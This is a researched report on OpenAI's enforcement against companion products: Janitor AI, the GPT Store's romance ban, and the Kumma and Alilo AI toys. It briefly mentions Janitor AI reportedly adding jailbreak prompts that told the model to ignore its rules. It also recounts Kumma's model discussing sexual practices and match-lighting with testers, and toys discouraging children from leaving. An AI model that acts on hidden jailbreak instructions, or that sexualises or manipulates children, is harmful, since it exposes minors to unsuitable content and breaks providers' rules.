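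Semafor found content more explicit than "romantic," including graphic sex with a werewolf. OpenAI's policies at the time prohibited erotic chat and content meant to arouse sexual excitement. Users told Semafor that the site banned content related to minors, but *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) named Janitor AI among the sites that made sexual role-play involving children easy. Zoltkowski and the founders of five other apps told Weiss and Sternlicht that they had safeguards or planned to add some. Weiss and Sternlicht wrote six months after the letter, so their findings can't establish what prompted it.

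OpenAI could have enforced its terms against Janitor AI as a contract if the site had its own API account. Without an account, the site had not accepted those terms, and OpenAI would have needed another argument, perhaps that the site was encouraging OpenAI's customers to break their contracts.

OpenAI also took technical action. Zoltkowski wrote that his website could not reach the API. OpenAI could have done this by rejecting any request from the site's servers or web address, regardless of whose key it used. When users supply their own keys, this is the closest a provider can come to shutting off an app, but people can get around it by sending their messages through an intermediary.

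The timing of the block is uncertain. On 20 September, Semafor wrote that OpenAI had cut Janitor AI off three months earlier, which would put the block in June, before the letter, though Semafor may have been rounding. At least one user was still connecting her own OpenAI account that September, and Zoltkowski says the ban "quietly disappeared" a few months after it began.

### Users who lost their accounts

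In *Janitor ai account terminated*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, about a dozen people reported losing accounts or being unable to pay for one. The first said the plot they had been building, based on the television series *House of the Dragon*, contained nothing sexual. Another said they had talked only to characters from the video game *Genshin Impact*, about "normal things". Someone writing in Portuguese denied any sexual use but said they had chatted with a sexual character as a joke among friends. One person more or less admitted breaking the rules and asked for the account back.

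Zoltkowski confirms that OpenAI disabled some users' accounts. The thread can't be used to estimate how many, because it attracted people who had the problem. There is also no way to check what they wrote to their characters.

Some of these users may have been telling the truth and still have broken OpenAI's rules. One forum member claimed that Janitor AI added "jail break prompts", which are designed to get a model past its safeguards, to whatever people typed. If the claim is correct, a harmless conversation about a video game would have reached OpenAI with an instruction to ignore its rules, and the user might never have seen that instruction. The character's description could have caused the same problem, because the site had to send it to the model even when the user's messages were innocent.

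Giving Janitor AI an API key may have been a violation in itself. OpenAI's *Why Was My Account Deactivated?* lists inappropriate sharing of API keys among its reasons for closing accounts, and its March 2023 terms prohibited customers from transferring keys without consent. A user could argue that pasting a key into a website doesn't transfer it to anyone. The site asked for the key as a routine part of setup, however, and few users would have considered whether providing it broke OpenAI's rules.

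Two people in the thread said that OpenAI closed their accounts when they had not used Janitor AI for a month or more. That would make sense if OpenAI searched old traffic for signs of the site and closed the matching accounts in batches. The instructions that Janitor AI added to every conversation would have been easy to search for, much as Rohrer claimed OpenAI had searched prompts for the name "Samantha". Such a search would find the site's users whether or not they had written anything sexual.

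Other forum members replied unofficially. One thought OpenAI would probably never restore an account that had been connected to Janitor AI, and another directed people to OpenAI's help site to appeal.

A forum member also blamed the arrangement itself, arguing that a company that makes customers obtain their own keys shifts the risk of losing access onto them. They said a reputable company would keep the keys on its own servers and bill customers for their usage. This criticism is fair, because Janitor AI decided how requests were put together, but users could lose their accounts over them.

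### Why closing accounts had limited force

OpenAI had a single account it could close for AI Dungeon, but not for Janitor AI once users brought their own. It could threaten the site, try to block its traffic, or find and punish users individually. Even if only 1% of the site's 3 million users had connected an OpenAI account, that would have been 30,000 accounts.

Closing an account did not necessarily stop its owner either. The woman who was still connecting her own account in September told Semafor that OpenAI had already banned her once. If it happened again, she planned to open another account with a phone number bought online for less than a dollar. She was already spending money on every conversation, so the cost of a new number probably would not have deterred her. Less determined people may well have given up, particularly if they had found the set-up difficult. Volunteers such as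 Kimaii, a student who later became a moderator, helped newcomers through it.

Banning individual users spared everyone else but did not directly penalize Janitor AI, which could keep its characters, name and audience. To put pressure on the site, OpenAI had to make using its model inconvenient or risky enough that people left.

Some users evidently stopped using the site or found it much less satisfying. Semafor quoted a popular Reddit post from September whose writer missed her artificial "husbands". A 19-year-old user thought it reasonable for OpenAI to keep sexual content from minors but unfair to ban adults who had paid. OpenAI was entitled to set conditions on its service regardless of who was paying, but people who lost accounts because of text the site had added have a stronger complaint.

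### A model of the site's own

The letter prompted Zoltkowski to build his own model, although he told Weiss and Sternlicht that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was the best chatbot for companions if people prompted it correctly. He started from an open-source model and planned to train it on the site's conversations, and he said he had hand-picked the best exchanges. Weiss and Sternlicht list Janitor AI among the apps that had used Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, but they don't say whether Zoltkowski built this model on it.

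Hand-picking the exchanges meant that a founder read users' private role-play to make the site independent of OpenAI. AI Dungeon's players had been furious when Latitude's staff read flagged stories to satisfy OpenAI. Many of the replies had presumably come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's ban on training competing models could have been an issue, as it was for Luka. But Luka had been OpenAI's customer. If only Janitor AI's users were customers, it is less clear that the ban applied to the site.

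Zoltkowski first looked for money with Martin Shkreli, an entrepreneur notorious for raising the price of a medicine and later convicted of a crime. He took Shkreli to meetings with venture capitalists, some of whom were put off. In September 2023, Zoltkowski told Semafor that Shkreli had left the project. Forbes Croatia reported that Shkreli had offered processors and funding for a share of the company, but that the promised payments never arrived. An investment from Sky9 Capital rescued the site.

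Sexual chatbots have trouble raising venture capital because many funds' agreements with their own investors exclude pornography, as a column in The Information explained. Janitor AI has still raised money, and Khosla Ventures led another round in May 2025. Zoltkowski won't disclose the total. The investor North Equity lists it as $3 million on its portfolio page, *JanitorAI*, but that figure may be out of date.

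The model, JanitorLLM, was available as a free test version by May 2024, when Dataconomy (2024) described how to select it in the site's settings. People who switched to it no longer needed an OpenAI account or paid for each message. OpenAI's action against the site's content had thus helped to remove a financial reason for users to end a conversation.

### The site's models in 2026

Janitor AI had 2.5 million daily users by May 2026 and claimed more than 15 million in total, according to Forbes' *Three Dudes Run The Biggest AI Romantic Fantasy Site For Women* (2026). That total is about five times the figure Zoltkowski gave two months after the letter. The company had three full-time employees.

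The site can change JanitorLLM, its default model, without asking a provider, but users still depend on the site to keep it working. RoboRhythms' blog post *JanitorAI JLLM Quality Drop in May 2026 Explained* (2026) reports that people complained of repetitive writing and new refusals after the company changed the model's design in April 2026. A second version was in training.

Users can also still bring their own keys. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One* explains how to set up an account with OpenRouter, a reseller (the site calls it a "proxy") that gives access to many companies' models through one API. *Part Two* covers models from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic, and recommends Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for "slow-burn romance". It names no OpenAI model, but NanoGPT, another reseller, has published instructions for using GPT-4o with Janitor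 AI.

When someone writes an explicit scene with Claude through a reseller such as OpenRouter, their account is with OpenRouter, and OpenRouter has the arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy forbids the scene, but closing OpenRouter's account would also cut off customers who have nothing to do with Janitor AI. OpenAI's November 2026 policies require resellers of this kind to get prior approval, which could give OpenAI more control over this route than it had over individual users in 2023.

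Most of Janitor AI's activity seems to take place outside OpenRouter. CodeSOTA's *Janitor AI* (2026), a snapshot of OpenRouter's figures from August, shows 2.3 million requests from the site in 30 days, or about 77,000 a day. Even if each daily request came from a different person, those people would make up only about 3% of the daily users reported in May. The requests averaged about 16,000 tokens, close to the 16,384-token limit that the site's guide recommends, so OpenRouter was probably receiving a long stretch of story with each new message.

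No other provider seems to have publicly acted against Janitor AI as OpenAI did, but providers can still block individual messages. In an August 2025 troubleshooting guide, Janitor AI warns that Google's Gemini 2.5 may fail without explanation when a prompt triggers a filter, and advises users to rephrase the message or choose a different model.

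## The GPT Store's ban on romantic companions, 2024

OpenAI had little control over Janitor AI because the site's users had their own accounts. It had far more control over the GPT Store, a marketplace inside ChatGPT that it opened on 10 January 2024. OpenAI ran the store, supplied the model and decided which products to list. Its rules banned products "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but people could still find such products there months later. The ban disappeared from OpenAI's policies in October 2025, the same month its chief executive promised erotica for adults in ChatGPT.

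### A marketplace inside ChatGPT

The store offers custom GPTs, or GPTs for short, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for particular purposes. The person who makes one, called the builder, writes instructions in ordinary language, such as a description of an affectionate girlfriend and how she talks, and can also upload documents and connect the GPT to outside services. None of this changes the underlying model, according to *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT places the builder's instructions before each conversation, as companion apps do with their character descriptions. Because making a GPT requires no programming, users made more than three million in the first two months, according to *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues).

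At launch, only people on a paid ChatGPT plan could use the store. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling* reported that the cheapest plan cost $20 a month. Anyone using a girlfriend chatbot there was therefore already paying OpenAI.

In the GPT Store, unlike in an ordinary companion app, OpenAI managed users' accounts and ran the conversations, and builders could not read what people wrote. OpenAI also stored the builders' instructions, which outside researchers could not see, so it was better placed than anyone else to judge what a GPT was for.

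When OpenAI removed a GPT, its builder could copy the instructions to another service in minutes, but the copy would lose the GPT's ratings, its place in the search results and its access to ChatGPT's subscribers. In *My GPT with Over 5000 Chats Removed from GPT Store Without Explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a builder described spending a month and a half developing and promoting a GPT. After the first removal notice, the builder changed everything that might have broken a rule. A second notice again gave no specific reason, and the builder found no way to appeal or restore the GPT. The post gives only the builder's side of the dispute.

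### What the rule covered

The policy revision of 10 January 2024 included the ban in its list of rules for the GPT Store. The same list banned profanity in GPTs' names. A separate rule barred builders from making tools unsuitable for minors, including ones with sexually explicit or suggestive content. A GPT that played a loving boyfriend without any sexual content could therefore break the rule on romance without breaking the one on sexual content.

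The word "dedicated" seems to have limited the ban to GPTs whose main purpose was romantic companionship. On an ordinary reading, it would not have covered a GPT that edited love stories or gave marriage advice. A general storytelling GPT that occasionally wrote a love scene would probably have been acceptable, but OpenAI did not publish a test for such cases.

Bai quotes the penalties as "warnings, sharing restrictions, or ineligibility for inclusion in the GPT Store or monetisation". These come from the general rules for building GPTs. Ineligibility mattered because OpenAI planned to start paying builders in the first quarter of 2024, based on how much people used their GPTs, as BOOM reported. It was preparing to reward builders for keeping people talking even as it banned romantic companions, a kind of product that does this.

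The API had separate rules that did not include the romance ban, so a developer could build a companion app on the same model and sell it elsewhere, subject to OpenAI's other restrictions. OpenAI may have been stricter in the GPT Store because the store carried its name, though it had also restricted romantic chatbots on the API in 2021.

### Girlfriends in the listings

Users broke the rule within two days, according to The Decoder, which named "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" among the offenders. Quartz searched the store for "girlfriend" and found at least eight such chatbots. Business Insider's *OpenAI's GPT Store is being flooded by AI girlfriend bots* (2024) repeated that count on 15 January. Eight is too few to call a flood in a store of this size, but the word "girlfriend" was often in the title, which is good evidence that OpenAI was not checking names carefully.

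Mashable ran a similar search four days after Quartz and found that some of the GPTs were gone. TechRadar then found that the store's search bar was missing and took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying to control the problem. The bar may have disappeared for another reason, and hiding it would have made the girlfriend GPTs harder to find without removing them.

OpenAI told Al-Sibai that it enforced its policies with automatic and manual systems and removed offending GPTs "as we see them", according to *OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT Store*. Al-Sibai could still find "Nadia, my girlfriend", which had been online for two months according to its page, so it predated both the store and the ban. OpenAI had either missed it or let it through when the store opened. The same builder also offered "Alex, my boyfriend". OpenAI did not say in its statement how many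 GPTs it had removed.

Searches for "girlfriend" still returned several of these chatbots when the authors of *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined the store that spring.

### How much OpenAI removed

No one has published a count of the romantic GPTs that OpenAI removed. Two groups of researchers reported rule-breaking GPTs to the company and tracked what happened, but neither gives a separate removal figure for romantic ones.

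Shen and colleagues searched the GPT Store every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. They used a language model to flag suspicious names, descriptions and suggested opening messages, and two people then checked the results. This left 2,051 GPTs that openly advertised a forbidden use. The researchers classed 174 of these as pornography, and "girlfriend" was a characteristic word in that group. They had no category for romantic companionship, so a non-sexual companion would not have been counted.

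On 11 September 2024 the group reported the 1,804 GPTs it had identified by then. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them, or 73%, were gone. OpenAI almost certainly removed most of them, because removals rose sharply after the report, though builders can also withdraw their own GPTs. Five builders had put up a replacement after losing an earlier GPT. One of them changed little more than the name, dropping the word "JAILBROKEN".

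Rodriguez and colleagues searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "boyfriend" and "relationship", along with terms related to hacking and homework, and tested 782 GPTs. Each GPT received five direct requests written to suit its description, and a language model judged the replies. A GPT failed if any reply broke the relevant rule, and 98% of the romantic GPTs failed.

That figure probably overstates how many of them were "dedicated" to romance. The researchers judged a GPT to be in violation if even one reply contained romantic role-play or sustained affectionate language. They also sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, which got the same verdict as the custom GPT about 93% of the time across all three subjects. If ChatGPT will itself play a boyfriend when asked, a GPT that does so may just be behaving like the model it runs on.

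Some romantic GPTs went further than ordinary ChatGPT by adopting explicitly romantic personas, and several linked to similar chatbots run by other companies. The store gave those companies free advertising, and losing a listing would not have affected the product it advertised.

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, the company expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which the researchers considered unworkable. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone, including some that simulated romantic partners. If the researchers had reported all 459 GPTs that failed across the three subjects, those seven were 1.5% of the total.

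OpenAI may have acted faster on the first report because those GPTs advertised the banned use, so a reviewer could confirm it by reading a few lines. Judging a GPT by its behaviour requires a conversation with it, but the cost is a poor reason to leave that work to the public. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the replies. At that rate, testing all 755,297 GPTs in the other study would cost about $9,700, plus the cost of running the conversations.

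False positives would have been a bigger problem. When the researchers compared their automated judge with a person on 40 replies, the judge got one wrong. At that rate, judging every GPT in the store once would produce nearly 19,000 mistakes. OpenAI would have needed people to check the results, or a much better appeal process than the one the builder on its forum encountered.

### How the ban ended

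The romance ban lasted about 21 months. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate lists of rules with a single set for all its products, which did not include the ban. OpenAI did not restore it in the November 2026 revision. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the 2025 change only as a move to "a universal set of policies" and gives no reason for dropping the ban.

GPTs must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, under a clause in its service terms that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in October. But those policies no longer specifically ban a GPT that acts as an adult's girlfriend. OpenAI can still withhold access when it thinks it necessary to protect people, so builders can't be sure that such a GPT would stay in the store.

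### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before the ban ended, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne* reported that users would also be able to choose a ChatGPT that behaved like a friend. Two months earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

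OpenAI postponed the December launch. By the middle of that month, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had given the first quarter of 2026 as the new target, according to *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* (Divya, 2025). Divya expected the "adult mode" to be off by default and available only to paying subscribers. OpenAI planned to start with text, without images, video or voice.

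OpenAI's own advisers had warned in January that the feature could encourage unhealthy emotional attachment and reach minors, according to Telepolis.pl's *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona*. OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages had at one point been wrong in about 12% of cases. Up to 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate among them could have let up to 12 million minors pass as adults. The software also made the opposite mistake, and some adults complained that ChatGPT was treating them as teenagers.

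In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode without setting a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had more urgent work, including improving ChatGPT's personality, personalising it and making it more proactive. All three changes could make people more attached to ChatGPT or bring them back more often, so the delay did not mean OpenAI was retreating from companionship in general.

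Thubron reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI had put the feature on indefinite hold as it concentrated on business customers. Investors had worried about the feature, and Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, had opposed it. In September, A Crítica reported that the feature still had no launch date.

Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers. On 18 August 2026, it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which does not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI tries to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*), so the protection depends on the same kind of age estimate that delayed adult mode.

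None of these announcements covered developers on the API, so those who built companion apps remained under the general usage policies. Adult mode was a feature of ChatGPT, where OpenAI can estimate an account holder's age or ask for identification. OpenAI has no accounts for the people who use other developers' companion apps.

### Age checks or customers

OpenAI's explanation is that better age checks would let it give adults more freedom, and its behaviour partly supports this. It tied erotica to age verification from the start, did not launch while the checks were unreliable, and built a stricter version for teenagers. A company that cared only about subscriptions could have just asked users to tick a box saying they were 18.

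A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI relaxed its rules once it wanted the customers that companion apps were serving. The timing of Altman's announcement fits this. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was cold, and many had cancelled their subscriptions. Competitors such as Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, already offered sexual conversation. Adult mode would probably have been a reason to pay for ChatGPT.

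This commercial motive probably explains why OpenAI made the promise when it did, since the age checks were not ready. It is a less convincing explanation for the end of the GPT Store ban. The store's romantic GPTs did not take subscribers from OpenAI, because people needed a ChatGPT account to use them. OpenAI also dropped the ban without reserving romance for its own products. It may have omitted the rule by accident when it merged three lists into one.

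The delay doesn't settle the question either. Unreliable age checks were a good reason to wait, but so were nervous investors and the prospect of more lawsuits. In March OpenAI mentioned competing priorities and the need to get the experience right.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features but leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. He is right that OpenAI can switch them off, at least for features such as implied affection, which it has now told the model to avoid with teenagers. But his argument about profit assumes that adults would be better off without these features. Some would be, but others choose a companion because it is affectionate, and OpenAI may have left the feature on for their sake as well as for the money.

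## The Kumma teddy bear and OpenAI's suspension of its maker, 2025–2026

OpenAI left some romantic chatbots in its own store for months after banning them. It acted much faster in November 2025, when a consumer group reported that a talking teddy bear named Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes with testers. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, about a day after the report came out. FoloToy stopped selling its toys but resumed sales within about two weeks, claiming to offer newer OpenAI models. In March 2026, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked.

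### A bear with a choice of models

The Singapore company FoloToy sells soft toys connected to language models. One of them, Kumma, is a $99 teddy bear with a battery, microphone and speaker zipped inside. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks. The toy sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and plays the reply through the speaker.

Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report is an annual review of toy safety by the US Public Interest Research Group's Education Fund (PIRG), the consumer group that tested the bear. One alternative was Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

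Parents could also use the website to write the bear's opening line and describe their child, though the description made no noticeable difference in PIRG's tests. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the testers found it gave no information about how the toy had been used. The company stated no age range for the bear and did not ask for a parent's consent before a child could talk to it.

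Kumma was a companion product as well as a toy. Its default opening line introduced it as "your best AI friend", and FoloToy was introducing a subscription at $4.90 a month. The bear could also run on other companies' models, so it would not necessarily stop talking if OpenAI closed FoloToy's account.

The bear may also have been riskier than its competitors by design. Subodha Kumar, a business professor at Temple University, told CNN that Kumma let a full language model respond freely, whereas other toys might combine a model with programming that avoids some content, as Bacon (2025) reported in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*

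### What the testers heard

PIRG bought four toys with a combined list price of $494. One of them, a plastic robot called Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test. The others were Kumma; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's chatbot); and Miko 3, a small robot with wheels and a screen.

The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. Some conversations were short, and others lasted between ten minutes and an hour. The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so Murray and colleagues call the published replies a sample. They do not say how often each toy gave an unsuitable answer, so the tests cannot show how likely a child was to hear one.

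Early in a conversation, all three toys usually avoided talking about sex, drugs and violence or told the tester to ask an adult. Kumma tended to give some information first. When the tester asked what cocaine was, Kumma called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, which seems a reasonable answer for an older child.

Kumma's safeguards broke down in longer conversations. In one, a researcher talked about the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent activities for a date, then mentioned "kink". The bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be most fun to explore. In another, it brought up role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children without being asked about either. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a toy that keeps asking follow-up questions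 encourages them.

PIRG's report attributes the most widely quoted replies to two different models:

| Kumma's reply | Model |
|---|---|
| Where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | GPT-4o |
| Detailed discussion of sexual topics | GPT-4o |
| Step-by-step instructions for lighting a match | Mistral Large |

Some news coverage confused the two models. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore attributes the advice on knives and pills to Mistral's model. In *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, Harding (2025) says the match instructions came from a bear that used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. PIRG ran the tests, so it is the better source. OpenAI could cut off only its own models, so if PIRG is right, a bear set to Mistral Large could have kept explaining how to light matches.

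FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, later complained that the testers had used words "a child wouldn't say", according to an AFP report in La Teja's *Juguetes con inteligencia artificial bajo la lupa*. He had a point about "kink", which PIRG also thought a child was unlikely to use. But children can pick up such words from older siblings or at school, and they could easily ask where the knives are. The bear also introduced much of the worst material itself.

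### Toys that discouraged children from leaving

PIRG also tested how the toys reacted when someone wanted to stop playing. Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged the tester from leaving. When one researcher asked Miko 3 whether they could go, the robot made a frightened face, shook its body and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the researcher left, it said it would be "very sad". Grok responded to one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead.

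Miko 3 sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video when a researcher asked to go and play with friends. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether its maker intended this to stop children from leaving. The robot may have misunderstood the request, but the video could distract a young child either way.

Other features of Miko 3 were plainly deliberate. The robot gave children virtual gems for playing every day, which they could exchange for digital stickers. After each exchange it suggested four more things to do, and the fourth sometimes required a subscription costing $14.99 a month. Parents who paid could set a daily time limit, but it applied only to part of the phone app. When the researchers set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept running after the time was up.

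Kumma was milder than the other two toys. When a tester said they had to go, it replied, "That's ok. Remember, I'm here whenever you want to talk." Like the others, it asked follow-up questions, but it had no rewards, and PIRG did not record it discouraging anyone from leaving.

Kumma, whose maker OpenAI suspended, was the only fully tested toy that did not try to keep people from ending a conversation. OpenAI's statement on the suspension cited rules against using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". OpenAI may also have supplied models for the other two toys. Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data, and Miko said on its website that a related robot used "GPT". OpenAI is not known to have acted against either company over how its toy responded when people tried to leave.

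A child's attachment to a toy can also help sell subscriptions. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews children's media, tested a different selection of AI toys and found that some were marketed as always-available companions but limited free use to 30 hours a month. After using up those hours, a child might have to persuade a parent to pay before the toy would talk again.

### The suspension and the return to sale

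| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | PIRG publishes its report |
| 14 November | OpenAI confirms that it has suspended FoloToy |
| Mid-November | FoloToy stops selling Kumma, then all its products |
| 19 November | FoloToy tells CNN that a safety audit is under way |
| 24 or 28 November | FoloToy announces that its toys are back on sale |
| 12 December | PIRG reports better results from a retest of Kumma |
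| January 2026 | FoloToy's chief executive says the company has moved to GPT-5 |
| March 2026 | PIRG reports OpenAI's statement that FoloToy's access is still revoked |

OpenAI told PIRG by email that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* dates the suspension to Friday 14 November, the day after the report was published, and Harding gives the same timing. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on Thursday 20 November, says the suspension came "earlier this week", which is probably a loose way of saying six days before.

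FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". When sales resumed, the company described the audit as a full week of review, testing and improvements to its safety software. Landymore's article dates the return to a Monday, evidently 24 November, while Bacon's report of 1 December dates FoloToy's announcement of it on X to a Friday, apparently 28 November. FoloToy may have announced the return more than once, and on either date most of the Christmas shopping season remained.

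A week is a short time to audit every product, and nobody outside the company is known to have checked the work. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules to its cloud system, so the changes could reach bears that people already owned. Wang told AFP that the company had also added a much wider vocabulary to its filters, and that the bear would now refuse inappropriate questions or say it didn't know. A longer list of forbidden words would catch the terms PIRG had used, but it would be less useful when a conversation becomes unsuitable through ordinary words, a problem AI Dungeon's filter had four years earlier.

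It is hard to tell how much of this FoloToy did because of OpenAI. The company could have switched the bear to Mistral's model and kept selling it, so losing GPT-4o did not force it to close its shop. The publicity probably mattered at least as much as the suspension, since few parents would buy a bear that was in the news for talking about sex. The suspension added to that publicity and allowed OpenAI to distance itself from the toy.

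OpenAI had its own reasons to act quickly. In June it had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and FoloToy's bear reflected badly on the use of ChatGPT's technology in toys. In mid-December, Mattel postponed its first product from the partnership, without mentioning Kumma. FoloToy was a far less important customer than Mattel, so its suspension is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a large toymaker with the same problem.

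The suspension's effect on children who already had a bear is unknown. Bears using GPT-4o might have stopped replying, or FoloToy might have switched them to another model without the children noticing. A toy that suddenly stops talking can upset a child. Harding recalls that parents in 2024 had to tell their children that Moxie, an $800 robot, would stop talking because its maker was going out of business.

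Shops can put pressure on toymakers too. ToyNews Online's blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) claims that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two AI toys that had been tested, and that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. Even if that is true of the shops, such a withdrawal would have had little effect on FoloToy in 2025, when PIRG found Kumma on sale through the company's own website.

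### What powered the bear afterwards

In late November 2025, FoloToy's website let owners choose GPT-5.1 Instant or GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access, and the article's headline states this as fact. But neither company replied to Landymore's question about it, and it was unclear which model the bear used by default.

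In January, Wang told AFP at a technology fair in Las Vegas that FoloToy had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But two months later, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked, although FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, according to Landymore in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

According to an unconfirmed report, FoloToy switched the bear to Coze, a chatbot-building service from the Chinese company ByteDance. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statement but harder to reconcile with Wang's. It would not settle which model generated the bear's replies, because Coze is a tool for building on language models, not a model itself. FoloToy's own publicity is no clearer. Geeky Gadgets' *FoloToy’s AI Sunflower Shows What Expressive, Responsible AI Toys Can Look Like*, a promotional article about another of its toys, credits a "proprietary AI system",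 which could mean FoloToy's own software built around another company's model.

Several explanations fit the evidence:

- FoloToy's claim was false. The name on a menu does not prove that the child's words go to that model.
- FoloToy opened a new OpenAI account under another name.
- FoloToy bought access through another company that had its own account with OpenAI.
- FoloToy used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Landymore raises this possibility, but GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so the menu would still have been wrong.
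- OpenAI restored FoloToy's access in November and withdrew it again before March. OpenAI's statement that access was "still" revoked makes this less likely.

OpenAI and FoloToy could both have been telling the truth. OpenAI knows whether it has closed the account in FoloToy's name, but it may not know that requests from another customer's account come from FoloToy's bears. OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so it is unclear whether FoloToy could have done anything to end it. Unless either company discloses more, outsiders cannot establish whether OpenAI ever lifted the suspension, whether FoloToy bypassed it, or which model the bears have used to talk to children since November 2025.

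Parents also have no say in how an AI toy changes after they buy it. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. The change to Kumma was probably an improvement, but it could have been for the worse.

PIRG's retest is the best evidence that the bear's behaviour improved. On 12 December, the group reported that Kumma no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or talked about kinks, according to Harding. The National (2025) also reported PIRG's statement that FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit. FoloToy knew which topics had caused the scandal and would have fixed those first, so passing the same test a month later does not show how the bear would handle an hour of unpublished questions. The retest also doesn't show why the behaviour changed, because either a newer model or stricter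 filters could have produced the same result.

### The Alilo bunny

That December, PIRG found another troubling toy, which OpenAI had difficulty connecting to any customer. The Smart AI Bunny comes from Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, China, that makes educational toys for children up to six. Alilo advertised the bunny as using GPT-4o mini and promised that children would be "never lonely" with it. In a PIRG video, the bunny explained what "kink" meant. It gave less detail than Kumma had, but Harding thought it seemed to encourage exploring the subject.

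OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was using the API some other way. Alilo did not respond to Harding.

Alilo's claim could simply have been false, since a well-known model helps to sell a toy. But the company could also have used GPT-4o mini without ever dealing with OpenAI. Suppose that it bought the bunny's conversation software from a supplier. The request might then travel like this:

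1. The child speaks, and the bunny sends the recording to the supplier's servers.
2. The supplier turns the speech into text and adds instructions for playing a friendly rabbit.
3. The supplier sends the text to OpenAI under its own API key, or to a reseller that uses a different key.
4. OpenAI's model writes a reply, which returns to the bunny by the same route.

OpenAI would see the supplier's or reseller's account, which might also carry messages from other toys, a homework app and a customer-service chatbot. The requests don't have to include Alilo's name. Even if OpenAI found the right account, closing it would cut off every product that relied on it, as with the resellers that Janitor AI's users now use. OpenAI could instead ask the supplier to drop the toy, but it would depend on the supplier to know its own customers and describe them honestly.

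OpenAI could also investigate by buying the toy, having an employee say a distinctive nonsense phrase to the bunny, and searching its API traffic for that phrase. Unlike the name "Samantha", which Rohrer claimed OpenAI had searched for, a phrase nobody else uses would not implicate innocent customers. The search would fail if OpenAI kept no record of the conversation and was not watching for the phrase as it arrived. OpenAI has not said how it investigated Alilo or what it found.

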